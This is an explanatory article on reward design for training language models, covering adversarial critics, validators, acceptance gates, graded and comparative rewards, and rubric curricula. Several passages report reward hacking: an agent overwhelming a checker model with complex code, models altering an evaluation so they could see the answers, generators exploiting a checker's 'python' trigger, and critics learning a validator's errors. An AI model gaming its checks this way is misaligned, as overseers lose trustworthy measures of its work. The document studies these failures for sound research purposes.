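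Suppose the critic gets 1 for a rejection, 0 for an acceptance, and an additional −3 when the judge finds its objection false. A false objection that wins 40% of the time and is penalized 20% of the time earns −0.2 on average, so the critic does better to concede. But a real, subtle objection that wins half the time earns −0.1 on average if the judge mistakes it for a false one 20% of the time, so the critic learns not to raise it. If the judge makes that mistake only 5% of the time, the objection earns +0.35. The penalty therefore helps only if the judge can tell real objections from false ones, which is harder when the objection is that a research proposal is too ambitious.

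The other fix is to have both sides write their closing statements at the same time, so the critic can't tailor its statement to the generator's. The critic could still agree at first and attack only in its closing statement, because the generator would write its own before seeing the attack. To prevent that, the judge would also have to disregard any objection that first appears in a closing statement.

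Elasky and colleagues used a simpler rule in their tests with untrained debaters. Their critic declared at the start whether it agreed with the answer and couldn't change sides. Enforcing this rule would prevent the late reversal, but a critic rewarded only when the answer is rejected would then disagree every time. Rewarding agreement is also hard. Without an answer key, the trainer's only option would be to reward the critic when the judge shares its view, and the generator and critic could then both win by agreeing on everything.

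Giving the generator the last word can let it fool the judge in place of the critic. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, a reply from the generator improved accuracy on programming questions and puzzles. On Lean proofs, it raised the generator's win rate but lowered its accuracy, presumably because the judge couldn't tell whether a confident defence of a proof was sound. False acceptances like these do more harm in training than the false rejections a harsh critic causes.

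If one side must speak last, it may therefore be better to let the critic do so, as long as good outputs still win more often than bad ones. A developer could monitor this by mixing problems with known answers into the training and checking which answers the judge accepts. This is only a partial safeguard for research proposals, because a judge that still recognises correct mathematics may already be rejecting good and bad proposals alike.

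## What changes when the critic must name a fault that can be checked?

A critic that has to persuade a judge can win with a false objection. *RLAC*, which introduced reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic in November 2025, removes persuasion from the reward. The critic names one specific fault, and a validator, such as a fact checker or a test run, checks whether the output has it. If it doesn't, the critic gets no reward.

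### From every requirement to a single one

The derivation starts from the rule that an output is correct only if it meets every requirement.

1. Each requirement has a check, which gives 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not.
2. The product of all the checks is 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise. The generator should make the expected value of this product as high as possible.
3. Because every check is 0 or 1, the product equals the smallest check. The checks 1, 1, 0 and 1 have a product of 0 and a minimum of 0.
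4. The minimum is the result of one check. A critic that always picks a failed requirement when there is one therefore gives the same verdict as checking them all.
5. The critic tries to make the result 0 and the generator tries to make it 1, so training becomes a game:

max (over generators) min (over critics) E[R(s, a, c)]

Here, s is the prompt, a is the output, c is the requirement that the critic picks, R is the result of the check, and E is the average over many games. Against a perfect critic, the generator's average reward equals the probability that it writes a fully correct output.

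*RLAC* refers to the worst requirement, but every failed check counts as 0, so the critic only has to find some fault, not the most serious one. A biography gets the same score for a wrong middle name as for an invented prison sentence.

### Who earns what

In the biography experiments, the generator writes ten texts about the same person. For each text, the critic gives a reason, a sentence number and a claim of at most eight words that it labels as false. The validator first confirms that the sentence contains the claim, since the critic could otherwise earn rewards by inventing errors. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia. The critic earns the reward if the claim is false, and the generator earns it if the claim is true.

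The critic objects to four claims in each text, and the text passes only if the validator upholds none of the objections. The trainer then applies direct preference optimisation to pairs of texts about the same person, one that passed and one that failed. It updates the critic in the same way, using pairs of objections to the same text, one that the validator upheld and one that it did not.

For code, the critic writes an input that it predicts the program will get wrong. The validator runs the program and a reference solution on this input and compares the results. Neither player has access to the reference solution.

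In one programming task, the generator had to write a function that resizes a drawing canvas and fills the new area with empty pixels. Its program returned a blank canvas of the right size, losing whatever the user had drawn. Before training, the critic tested the program on an empty canvas, where the mistake makes no difference. After training, it used a canvas with four filled pixels. The task doesn't explicitly say that a resize must keep the drawing, so whether losing it counts as a fault depends on the reference solution.

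### A biography with two false claims

Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, two of them false. A single random check catches an error 10% of the time, so the generator's expected reward is 0.90. A critic that finds an error 70% of the time reduces it to 0.30. Matching this critic would take nine random checks.

The last two columns of the table give the expected reward after the generator corrects one or both errors. These values hold if the critic is equally likely to notice either error and notices each independently.

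| Method of checking | Two errors | One error | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random claim | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| A critic that finds an error 70% of the time | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| A perfect critic, or all 20 claims | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

With the random check, the average reward equals the share of claims that are true, so correcting an error raises it by only 0.05. With the imperfect critic, correcting the first error raises the reward by 0.25.

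With a perfect critic, the generator gets no reward for correcting one error if others remain. If it rarely writes a flawless biography, nearly all its attempts get 0 and it has little to learn from. A critic that misses some errors may therefore work better early in training, although the derivation assumes a perfect critic.

### Results on biographies

The main measure is FactScore, the share of a text's claims that Wikipedia supports. *RLAC* used 120 people as biography subjects for training and 50 others for testing. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies with Qwen3-8B as both generator and critic.

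| Training | True claims | False claims | FactScore | Validator checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| A fixed reward model | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| Exhaustive checking | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic and validator | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic's version used 5.7 times fewer checks than exhaustive checking, mainly because it checks four claims per biography instead of about 30. This count excludes the compute needed to train and run the critic, a model as large as the generator. The saving is therefore greatest where each check takes a lot of resources.

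The lead in FactScore is less secure. The team repeated the experiment three times with the smaller Qwen3-4B, and the critic's version averaged 0.831 against 0.793, with standard deviations of about 0.016. If the larger model's results vary as much, two runs would typically differ by about 0.02 by chance, which is about as large as the gap between 0.889 and 0.867. The critic's version also scored higher on texts about medical conditions, at 0.955 against 0.945. It seems to be about as accurate as exhaustive checking, and possibly better.

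It also produced slightly fewer true claims than exhaustive checking (24.33 versus 25.10), though more than the untrained model. Part of its lead in FactScore comes from writing less.

Exhaustive checking has its own weakness, which may explain why it didn't win. It splits a text into small claims that often overlap. From one sentence that calls Aaron Kwok a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor, a model may extract "is a singer", "is a Hong Kong singer" and "is a renowned Hong Kong singer". Each counts separately, so one safe statement can raise the average more than once.

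The same fact checker supplied the reward and produced the test scores, so writing that misleads the checker would raise both. Training with exhaustive checking has the same advantage, but training with the fixed reward model doesn't, so the comparison with the fixed reward model is less fair.

The scores also don't measure the derivation's objective. If errors fell at random, an average of three false claims per biography would leave only about 5% of biographies free of errors. The generator became more accurate on average but was still far from reliably writing fully correct biographies.

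### Results on code

The code experiments compare average scores on several standard programming tests. The method with the critic used 2,000 training problems, about 9% of the 22,000 that the other methods used.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| A fixed reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| The dataset's own tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| Critic and validator | 53.2 | 56.6 |

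The critic's version leads in both columns, but it beats training on the dataset's tests by less than a point. The more striking result is that it needed only 2,000 problems. However, *RLAC* doesn't report a run that used the dataset's tests as the reward on those same problems, so 2,000 may be enough for any method.

The critic's version also depends indirectly on the dataset's tests. The dataset has no reference solutions, so the team had a Qwen model write them and kept those that passed the tests. When GPT-4o wrote the reference solutions instead, the Instruct model's average was almost the same, at 56.5.

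### Does the critic have to learn?

To find out, the team also trained generators against a critic with fixed parameters. The results on eight-sentence biographies with Qwen3-4B were as follows.

| Training | True claims | False claims | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Fixed critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |
| Validator replaced by random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |

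The fixed critic led to the higher FactScore, but the generator achieved it by writing less, and it made fewer true claims than the untrained model. *RLAC* calls this score superficial. Most readers would probably prefer the fuller biographies, but the reward doesn't favor them. It is all-or-nothing, so an extra true claim adds nothing and an extra false one can lose the whole reward. Leaving claims out is therefore a legitimate way to score well, though the instruction to write eight sentences limits how much the generator can omit.

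The validator's verdicts during training are better evidence in favor of training the critic. By the end, the fixed critic was right in about 19% of its objections, while the trained critic was still right in about 40%. About 18% of claims in the test biographies were false, so the fixed critic did little better than picking claims at random. The trained critic's objections also became more specific. In a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud, the untrained critic disputed that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States. The trained critic disputed that she had led a Friday prayer in a mosque, because the prayer took place in a church hall.

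On code, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the generator is less clear. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, the generator solved 93.3% of problems with the trained critic and 92.1% with the fixed one, a difference of two problems out of 164. With GPT-4o's reference solutions, the generator with the trained critic also scored 92.1%.

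### What if the critic or the validator is wrong?

Checking one requirement is equivalent to checking them all only if the critic never misses a fault. A real critic misses many, and the generator can keep those errors. Here both start as copies of the same model, and the critic has to rely on its existing knowledge, so a false belief they share is especially hard to catch. Training may help somewhat, since the critic can learn from the verdicts that some kinds of claim, such as job titles, are often wrong, even when it lacks the facts.

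The validator's mistakes also matter more than they would in random checking. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of true claims. Checking one random claim would then fail a perfect biography 2% of the time. But if the biography has 20 claims, there is a 33% chance that the validator would reject at least one, and a critic that learns which claims these are can make the biography fail that often. Training therefore still rewards the critic for finding the validator's errors, though the critic no longer has to bluff a judge.

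The generator too can find weaknesses in the validator, particularly when the validator is partly a language model. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent in training learned to insert increasingly complex code into its outputs, which overwhelmed the model that checked them and led it to accept failures.

Some related methods for code guard against invalid objections by checking the tests themselves. In *ATGen* (2025), the model that writes tests must produce one that is valid and exposes a fault. *Code-A1* (2026) first runs every proposed test on a known correct solution and corrects the expected answer if the test writer got it wrong. *ExecuCritic* (2026) found no reward hacking in a similar system, plausibly because the results of running programs constrain its critic. The system needs an executable test for every training prompt, which rules out tasks such as writing documentation unless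 someone builds a substitute.

### Can a language model stand in for the validator?

While testing a method of their own in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt RLAC for tasks such as recognising humour in a video clip, where no program or encyclopedia can check the answer. The critic quotes a passage from the generator's answer and states the claim it makes. An untrained copy of the model then decides whether the clip or conversation supports that claim. This copy isn't shown the rest of the answer or told that a critic chose the claim, as this might bias it towards rejection.

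The table compares this design with having the untrained copy judge the answers directly. Both columns show the change in points from the starting model.

| Task | Direct judgement | Critic names a claim, model checks it |
|---|---|---|
| A person's intent | +2.08 | +1.50 |
| Sentiment | +2.49 | +2.29 |
| Humour | −2.67 | −1.15 |
| A user's preferences | +2.01 | +10.55 |

Preferences were the only area where the critic clearly helped. Ong and colleagues note that users often state their preferences earlier in the conversation, so the model could probably check many of the critic's claims against the conversation. It couldn't look up whether a remark is funny. The comparison may understate what the method can do, because the team reduced the critic's training data to save compute. Still, splitting an answer into claims doesn't seem to help much when the model can't check those claims.

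### What could a validator check in a research proposal?

*RLAC* suggests that the method should extend to scientific writing. Parts of a research proposal do make claims that a validator could check.

| Part of the proposal | What a validator could do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Look up the paper and compare it with what the proposal says about it | Whether the proposal omits important work |
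| Prior publication | Compare the proposal with an earlier paper that the critic names | How much similarity is too much |
| Arithmetic | Recalculate the budget or the sample size | Whether the assumptions are sensible |
| A pilot run | Carry out a small version of the experiment | Whether the result holds at full scale, and whether it matters |

Prior publication is a fault that suits this design well. Nobody can prove that an idea is new, but a critic can show that it isn't by naming one paper that already contains it. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) cites work by Gupta and Pruthi showing that AI-generated research ideas often repeat earlier work without credit, so critics would often have such a paper to name. Someone must still judge whether the paper contains the same idea, as the panel did when it compared research ideas with published papers.

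A pilot run is the most informative check, but it takes the most compute. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Yang and colleagues built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a score. One of its two problems was to improve the training of a small language model within 25 minutes. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same training runs, reports that each idea for this problem needed eight GPUs and a full batch needed 1,024. An idea whose code failed to run received a score of 0.

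When Si and colleagues trained a generator on these scores, the average idea improved but the best one didn't. The generator settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. Part of the reason is that an ambitious idea scores no better than a worthless one if it fails because of a programming error. In research, a single excellent idea can be worth more than many decent ones, so the generator may become less useful even as its average score rises.

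Models can also game checks that run a program. During early development, models repeatedly changed the small language model so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. The team then rewrote the evaluation to prevent this.

No such check establishes whether a proposal is important, original in an interesting way, or worth a year of someone's time. The all-or-nothing rule makes this worse, because an excellent proposal fails over one wrong page number while a dull one with no false statements passes. The rule also rewards vagueness. If each checkable claim has a 95% chance of being right, a proposal with 20 such claims survives a perfect critic 36% of the time, and one with five survives 77% of the time. Leaving out a fact does only modest harm to a biography, but a research proposal needs specific claims.

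People can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do next. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gave two models the results of an experiment in which training on pilot runs had produced simpler and simpler ideas. More than 90% of ideas ran successfully overall, but complex ones succeeded less often. Claude Opus 4.5 concluded that getting ideas to run was no longer the problem and proposed changing the training objective. GPT-OSS-120B concluded that complex ideas were failing because the system that ran them wasn't good enough, and proposed improving it. The benchmark marks the second choice as correct because the researchers who ran the experiment had recommended it. But both models had the success rates right, so a validator that checked only those figures would have passed both proposals.

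## How does an acceptance gate differ from a graded or comparative reward?

An acceptance gate accepts or rejects each output, as the panel that Salimi and colleagues built does with research ideas. A graded reward gives each output a score, such as the share of the judge's votes that a solution receives in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues. A comparative reward depends on how an output fares against other outputs. One judge could supply any of these rewards, but the generator would learn something different from each.

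### Four uses of a verdict

Suppose a generator writes eight proposals for the same research question and a judge assesses them. A developer can use the verdicts in four ways.

| Use | What the generator learns to do | When learning stops |
|---|---|---|
| Filter: people read only the accepted proposals | Nothing, because training doesn't use the verdicts | It never starts |
| 0/1 reward: each accepted proposal earns 1 | Pass, by any margin | When all eight pass or all eight fail |
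| Graded reward: each proposal earns a score | Raise whichever part of the score is easiest to raise | When all eight get the same score |
| Comparative reward: each proposal earns its share of wins against the others | Beat its own other proposals | Almost never, because some proposals always win |

If an acceptance gate is used only as a filter, accepting a bad proposal wastes an hour of someone's reading time but doesn't make the next proposal worse. In training, a false acceptance also affects what the generator writes next. Strictness is manageable in a filter because the generator can write more proposals. If 10% of proposals deserve acceptance, and the judge accepts 30% of those and nothing else, the generator has to write about 33 proposals for each one that passes. In training, the same strictness leaves most groups of sampled proposals with no acceptances, so the generator learns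 nothing from them.

A 0/1 reward gives the generator no reason to improve a proposal that already passes, and no extra reward for pleasing the judge a little more. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write that many developers reduce rewards to 0 or 1 to make hacking harder. The drawback is that when the judge gets a borderline proposal wrong, the generator gains or loses the full reward.

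### One acceptance in a group of eight

The table shows the advantages that GRPO calculates from a 0/1 reward, with and without dividing by the standard deviation. The last column gives the size of the whole group's update. Bay and Yearick prove that this size is proportional to the standard deviation if the trainer divides by it, and to the square of the standard deviation if not.

| Accepted | Accepted / rejected, with division | Accepted / rejected, without division | Size of update, with / without division |
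|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.88 / −0.13 | 0.33 / 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 | 0.43 / 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 | 0.50 / 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.13 / −0.88 | 0.33 / 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / 0 |

An accepted proposal is reinforced most strongly when it is the only one in its group of eight to pass. If the judge accepted it by mistake, the generator learns that mistake, and any good proposals among the other seven become less probable. Not dividing by the group's standard deviation helps somewhat, because a group with one acceptance then has 44% of the influence of an evenly split group, instead of 66%.

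When a judge is strict, a group with any accepted proposals usually has exactly one. If each proposal has a 3% chance of passing, this is true of about nine in ten such groups.

### Silent groups

Bay and Yearick call a group silent if all its outputs get the same reward. If each output passes with probability a, the share of silent groups of size G is

a^G + (1 − a)^G

Suppose 10% of ideas deserve acceptance, and a panel accepts 30% of those and none of the others. Each idea then has a 3% chance of passing, so in 0.97⁸, or 78%, of groups of eight, no idea passes and the generator gets no training signal. With 320 training questions, about 69 provide a signal in each pass through the data. If only 2% of ideas deserve acceptance, 95% of groups have no passing idea, and about 15 questions provide a signal.

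These figures assume that every question is equally hard. If difficulty varies, more groups give no training signal at the same average pass rate. For example, if ideas had a 6% chance of passing on half the questions and no chance on the rest, 80% of groups would give no signal, instead of 78%.

Larger groups help, but they take more compute. At a 3% pass rate, the generator needs 23 ideas per question for an even chance of at least one acceptance. The panel makes five calls to a large model for each idea, or 115 calls per question, and half of the questions would still provide no training signal.

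Groups that give no training signal are common in mathematics too. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would give none on Big-Math, a collection of more than 215,000 problems with recorded success rates. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a small model was trained on school mathematics. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 0.08% of questions correctly, so 99.4% of groups of eight would have given no signal, leaving about 40 useful groups in a run of 6,400. Adding three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups then gave a signal.

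The problem also grows during training. *What Broke & Why* explains that a 0/1 reward pushes groups towards unanimity, with every output passing on easy prompts and failing on hard ones, so fewer and fewer prompts remain useful. It advises developers to record the share of unanimous groups from the first step, and either to use a graded reward or to leave those groups out. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves them out. This keeps them from diluting the update, but the trainer has already used compute to generate and judge their ideas.

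### When "perfect precision" allows mostly false rewards

The panel's precision of 1.00 comes from a benchmark with about 55 matches and 122 non-matches. Salimi and colleagues don't work out what this implies for training, but their figures allow a rough calculation.

The panel accepted none of the 122 non-matches. By the usual 95% standard, this rules out only false acceptance rates above about 2.4%.

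If a share b of ideas match and the panel wrongly accepts a share f of the rest, then

precision = 0.30b / (0.30b + f(1 − b))

| Share of ideas that match | f = 0 | f = 0.5% | f = 2.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31%, as in the benchmark | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

In the bottom right corner, 80% of the rewards go to ideas that don't match. The benchmark result doesn't rule this out, and the training statistics wouldn't reveal it. When 2% of ideas match and there are no false acceptances, only 5% of groups contain an acceptance. A false acceptance rate of 2.4% raises that to 21%, and a developer tracking the share of groups without an acceptance might mistake the drop for progress.

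The true rate could be well below 2.4%. The benchmark includes ideas that had fooled earlier judges, so its non-matches may be harder to reject than the average idea early in training. Later in training, the generator may find ways to fool the judge that the benchmark doesn't cover.

### Do false acceptances always mislead the generator?

The generator could still learn to produce matching ideas even with a precision of only 0.20. In that example, a matching idea passes 30% of the time and any other idea 2.4% of the time. Matches are more than twelve times as likely to earn a reward, so on average training makes them more common.

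Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, bring together 58 studies of such errors. If the errors depend only on whether an output deserves acceptance, they slow learning by a factor of

J = recall − false acceptance rate

This holds exactly when the trainer subtracts the mean and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the generator keeps improving as long as J is above zero, and the errors mostly affect how quickly. One study in the survey reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and a model's score on a standard test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without the reversals. Other models were less robust, and one collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

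By this measure, the panel is worse than the single judge it replaced. The panel's J is at most 0.30. The single judge has a recall of 0.49 and wrongly accepted about 5 of the 122 non-matches, which gives a J of 0.45. If all errors were random, the generator would learn about one and a half times as fast from the single judge.

There is some evidence that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections at the same J. In programming experiments with J held at 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. This favours a strict judge, but the benefit is too small to offset a drop in J from 0.45 to 0.30.

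The case for the panel therefore depends on errors that aren't random. If the judge accepts bad outputs because of a feature that the generator can produce at will, the false acceptance rate will rise above 2.4%. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic training in which the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When such a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

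Salimi and colleagues' generator found several tricks of this kind, so they had good reason to put precision first. But the number of false acceptances on a fixed benchmark is a poor measure of this danger, because one false acceptance that the generator can reproduce is worse than ten that it can't. Gupta and Joshi suspect that fixed tests generally underestimate the problem, though they note that nobody has measured this directly during training.

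### Partial credit

A graded reward provides a training signal where a gate gives none, because it separates proposals that the gate would treat alike. If the panel judged each idea eight times, an idea that won three votes would earn more than one that won none, even though a majority vote would reject both.

Dividing by the standard deviation can spoil this because it magnifies small leads. If one idea in a group of eight wins one vote out of eight and the others win none, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, the same as if it had won all eight votes. Without the division, the idea's advantage would be 0.11 with one vote and 0.88 with all eight.

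Scores can also bunch together. In *QUEST* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, a judge rated each rubric criterion as unsatisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied. About half of all reports scored close to the maximum, which made good and poor reports hard to tell apart. *QUEST* suggests this may be because a judge tends to be generous when it has nothing to compare a report to.

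Another weakness of a rubric total is that points are interchangeable, so a proposal can make up for an invented citation with clear writing and a good title. One remedy is to withhold the other points if a proposal fails certain requirements.

*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for small web applications, which a generator writes from a plain-language request. The reward distinguishes three ways an application can fail: being unusable, leaving out something the user asked for, or looking wrong.

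| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong output format, or errors in the source code | 0 |
| Valid code that fails when it runs | 0.1 |
| Code that runs | 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P) |

P is the sum of the penalties for unmet requirements, capped just below 1. Each penalty depends on how badly the application violates the requirement and on whether the requirement is a core function, a rule for correct behaviour, or a visible effect. An application with penalties of 0.3 and 0.1 gets 0.68. One that runs but does nothing right gets slightly more than 0.2, which is still higher than the score for one that crashes. Good presentation therefore can't make up for code that doesn't run. But penalties for presentation and function are added into the same total, so only their sizes keep polish from outweighing function.

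A language model derives the requirements from the request before training. The generator sees the same expanded request, so the judge can't penalize an application for lacking something that nobody asked for. A model also checks whether the application meets the requirements, mainly by reading the code.

The same starting model went through four kinds of training. The table gives the share of applications that passed MiniAppBench, a benchmark for this task.

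| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model, already fine-tuned on examples | 26.85% |
| 1 if the application meets every requirement, otherwise 0 | 27.00% |
| Graded reward | 33.00% |
| Graded reward, with a penalty on faulty code in every application | 37.00% |
| Graded reward, with extra weight on faulty code only in below-average applications | 41.25% |

The model learned almost nothing from the all-or-nothing reward. Jin and colleagues say this is because the reward treats every application with an unmet requirement alike. This is plausible, but silent groups, in which every attempt gets the same reward, may not fully explain the result. If every training task had a 27% chance of success, only about 8% of groups of eight would be silent. Either success varied a great deal between tasks, or the training requirements were much stricter than the benchmark's. The pass rates are averages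 over eight rounds of evaluation, but each kind of training has only one figure, so they don't show how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

The last two rows use information that a single number leaves out. When the judge finds a fault, it also identifies the lines of code that probably caused it. If the application has a negative advantage, the trainer multiplies the update on those tokens by 3 and on related code by 1.5. If the advantage is positive, the trainer gives the faulty code no extra weight and multiplies the update on the sound code by 1.2. Penalizing the faulty code in every application worked less well, perhaps because it partly reversed the updates that favored the better applications.

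Locating the fault added 8.25 points, while grading the reward added 6. In debate, a critic's objection often identifies exactly what is wrong with a proposal, but the designs that turn argument into a reward discard that information and keep only the final number.

The method also raised the score on a second benchmark, ArtifactsBench, from 71.71 to 76.19. But the pass rate for tools, one category of application, fell from 31.58% to 24.14%. A research proposal has fewer requirements that a model can check by reading, so the score for a proposal that passes the gates would depend more on the judge's taste.

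### Rewards for beating other outputs

People often find it easier to choose the better of two essays than to score either one out of ten. A comparative reward relies on this. If the judge compares each of eight proposals with the other seven, a proposal's reward can be the share of comparisons it wins.

When the judge ranks the eight proposals consistently, their rewards are 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0, whether all eight are brilliant or all eight are worthless. The group therefore always provides a training signal, even when nothing is left to learn. If the judge can't tell the proposals apart and chooses at random, some will still win more often than others, and the generator will learn from those chance differences.

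*MatrixReward* (2026) trained a model using a judge that compares outputs on each criterion of a rubric. The model averaged 63.02 points across four benchmarks of open-ended writing, while a version whose judge scored each output separately averaged 57.86.

In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the pairwise judge did worse than an ordinary one, but it often had to choose between equally correct solutions. Two stories or research proposals are seldom equally good, so a forced choice between them is more likely to reflect a real difference. It may still reflect style, length or which text the judge read first.

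*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) addresses some of these biases. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the trainer drops the pair if the two verdicts disagree. The shortest winner gets the largest reward, which discourages padding but could also teach the generator to leave out useful detail.

A comparative reward also depends on how strong the opponent is. After its rubric scores bunched near the top, *QUEST* had the judge compare each report with one by a stronger model. The agent lost nearly every time, so almost all rewards were zero. Comparing a generator's outputs with each other avoids this problem because they are about equally good.

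### Rubric Curriculum RL

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with criteria that change during training. Its main task is writing short fiction, and the generator is Qwen3-4B.

1. The generator writes eight stories for the same prompt.
2. A fixed copy of the starting model compares the stories in pairs, on one criterion at a time.
3. For each criterion, a story's reward is its share of wins against the other seven.
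4. Training starts with a single criterion, which is whether the story follows the prompt. Every 100 steps, the trainer adds another, such as plot, character or pacing, up to a total of 13.
5. The newest criterion makes up half of the reward, and the older ones share the other half equally.

When the fifth criterion is added, it has a weight of 0.5 and the other four have 0.125 each. The changing weights are meant to stop the generator from exploiting any one criterion for too long. Motwani and colleagues found that this exploitation happens even when the reward comes from comparisons. They trained several models on one criterion each, and the models kept improving on their criterion, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

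Judging one criterion at a time also makes each verdict more informative. Under simplifying assumptions, an overall verdict that weighs 13 criteria equally contains about 1/13², or less than 1%, of the information about any one of them, such as dialogue, that a direct comparison on that criterion would provide.

The judge is no more capable than the generator was at the start, so there is a question of how the generator can learn from it. Motwani and colleagues answer with a simple product. Draw two stories and keep the one the judge prefers. The expected gain in quality is

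gain = μ × ν

where μ is the average difference in quality between two stories, and ν is how much better than chance the judge is at picking the better one, with larger differences counting for more. If two stories differ by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge is right 70% of the time regardless of the difference, the gain is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They prove that a small, idealized training step improves the generator in proportion to this gain.

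The product reaches zero if the stories stop differing or if the judge can no longer tell which is better. It turns negative if the generator learns to write stories that the judge prefers for bad reasons. The proof covers a single step and requires the judge to still be better than chance on the stories the generator writes at that point.

Three human annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and preferred the trained model's story to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. This is good evidence that the stories improved, because the annotators had no part in the training. The comparison doesn't show which part of the method was responsible, but the following runs separate the two parts. The fiction column gives the win rate against the starting model on the FictionBench benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as judge. The health column gives the improvement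 on HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions.

| Criteria | Verdicts | Fiction | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the start | Separate scores | 57.5% | +8.26% |
| All from the start | Comparisons | 69.6% | – |
| Added one at a time | Separate scores | 55.7% | +13.40% |
| Added one at a time | Comparisons | 73.9% | +14.60% |

In fiction, most of the gain came from comparisons. Adding criteria one at a time gained another 4.3 points, but this is hard to distinguish from chance because each FictionBench run compares only 40 pairs of stories, and three random orders of the criteria gave win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. On another writing benchmark, comparisons that used all the criteria from the start scored 82.0, against 80.9 for the full method.

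In health, most of the improvement came from adding the criteria one at a time, and comparisons contributed little. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to check. A judge can see whether an answer lists a drug's side effects without comparing it to another answer. This would favour scoring a research proposal separately on points such as whether it names a control group, and comparing it with other proposals to judge its originality.

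In the runs with separate scores and a fixed rubric, the graded training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve. The stories became more repetitive, and some contained strings of meaningless symbols. With comparisons and changing criteria, the stories were less repetitive than the starting model's.

Eight stories make 28 pairs, so judging each pair on 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons per prompt. Sixteen stories would take 1,560. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) takes its rewards from tournaments within the group. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a similar format could preserve most of the benefit with far fewer comparisons.

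### Drift

Each comparison produces one win and one loss, so the average win rate is always one half. The generator can't raise this average by exploiting the judge, but it also doesn't measure whether the outputs are getting better or worse.

Suppose all eight proposals for a question cite papers that don't exist. If the judge compares them with each other, the invented citations don't lower any proposal's reward, because its rivals have the same fault. The rewards therefore don't penalize a generator that gradually picks up this habit. If the judge scored each proposal separately, all eight would score badly, but subtracting the group's mean would remove that signal from the update. A developer would see the average fall, but the generator would learn nothing from it until one of the eight had real citations.

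A combined reward could reduce the risk. A validator would first check each proposal's citations and give 0 to those that failed, and the judge would compare only the rest. If every proposal in a group failed, the group would provide no training signal, and the developer could see the problem in the rejection rate. But a weakness that all the proposals share, such as a preference for safe and predictable experiments, would still go unpunished unless the validator checked for it.

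## What does the generator learn when the judge checks only part of the task?

A weakness can also go unpenalized because nobody asked the judge to look for it. Training will then make the outputs worse even if the judge follows its instructions perfectly.

### A judge that sees only the method

Suppose every research idea has a method quality m between 0 and 1, and better methods are harder to carry out, with feasibility f = 1 − m². The idea's true quality is the average of m and f, but the judge checks only the method, so the reward is m.

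| Method quality m (the reward) | Feasibility f | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

If training raises the generator's m from 0.4 to 1, the reward rises from 0.4 to 1.0 while true quality falls from 0.62 to 0.50. The final ideas are no better than an idea with no method, which is fully feasible because there is nothing to carry out.

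The reward and true quality rise together until m = 0.5, so a developer who inspects the ideas early will conclude that the training works. The reward keeps rising in the same way after that point.

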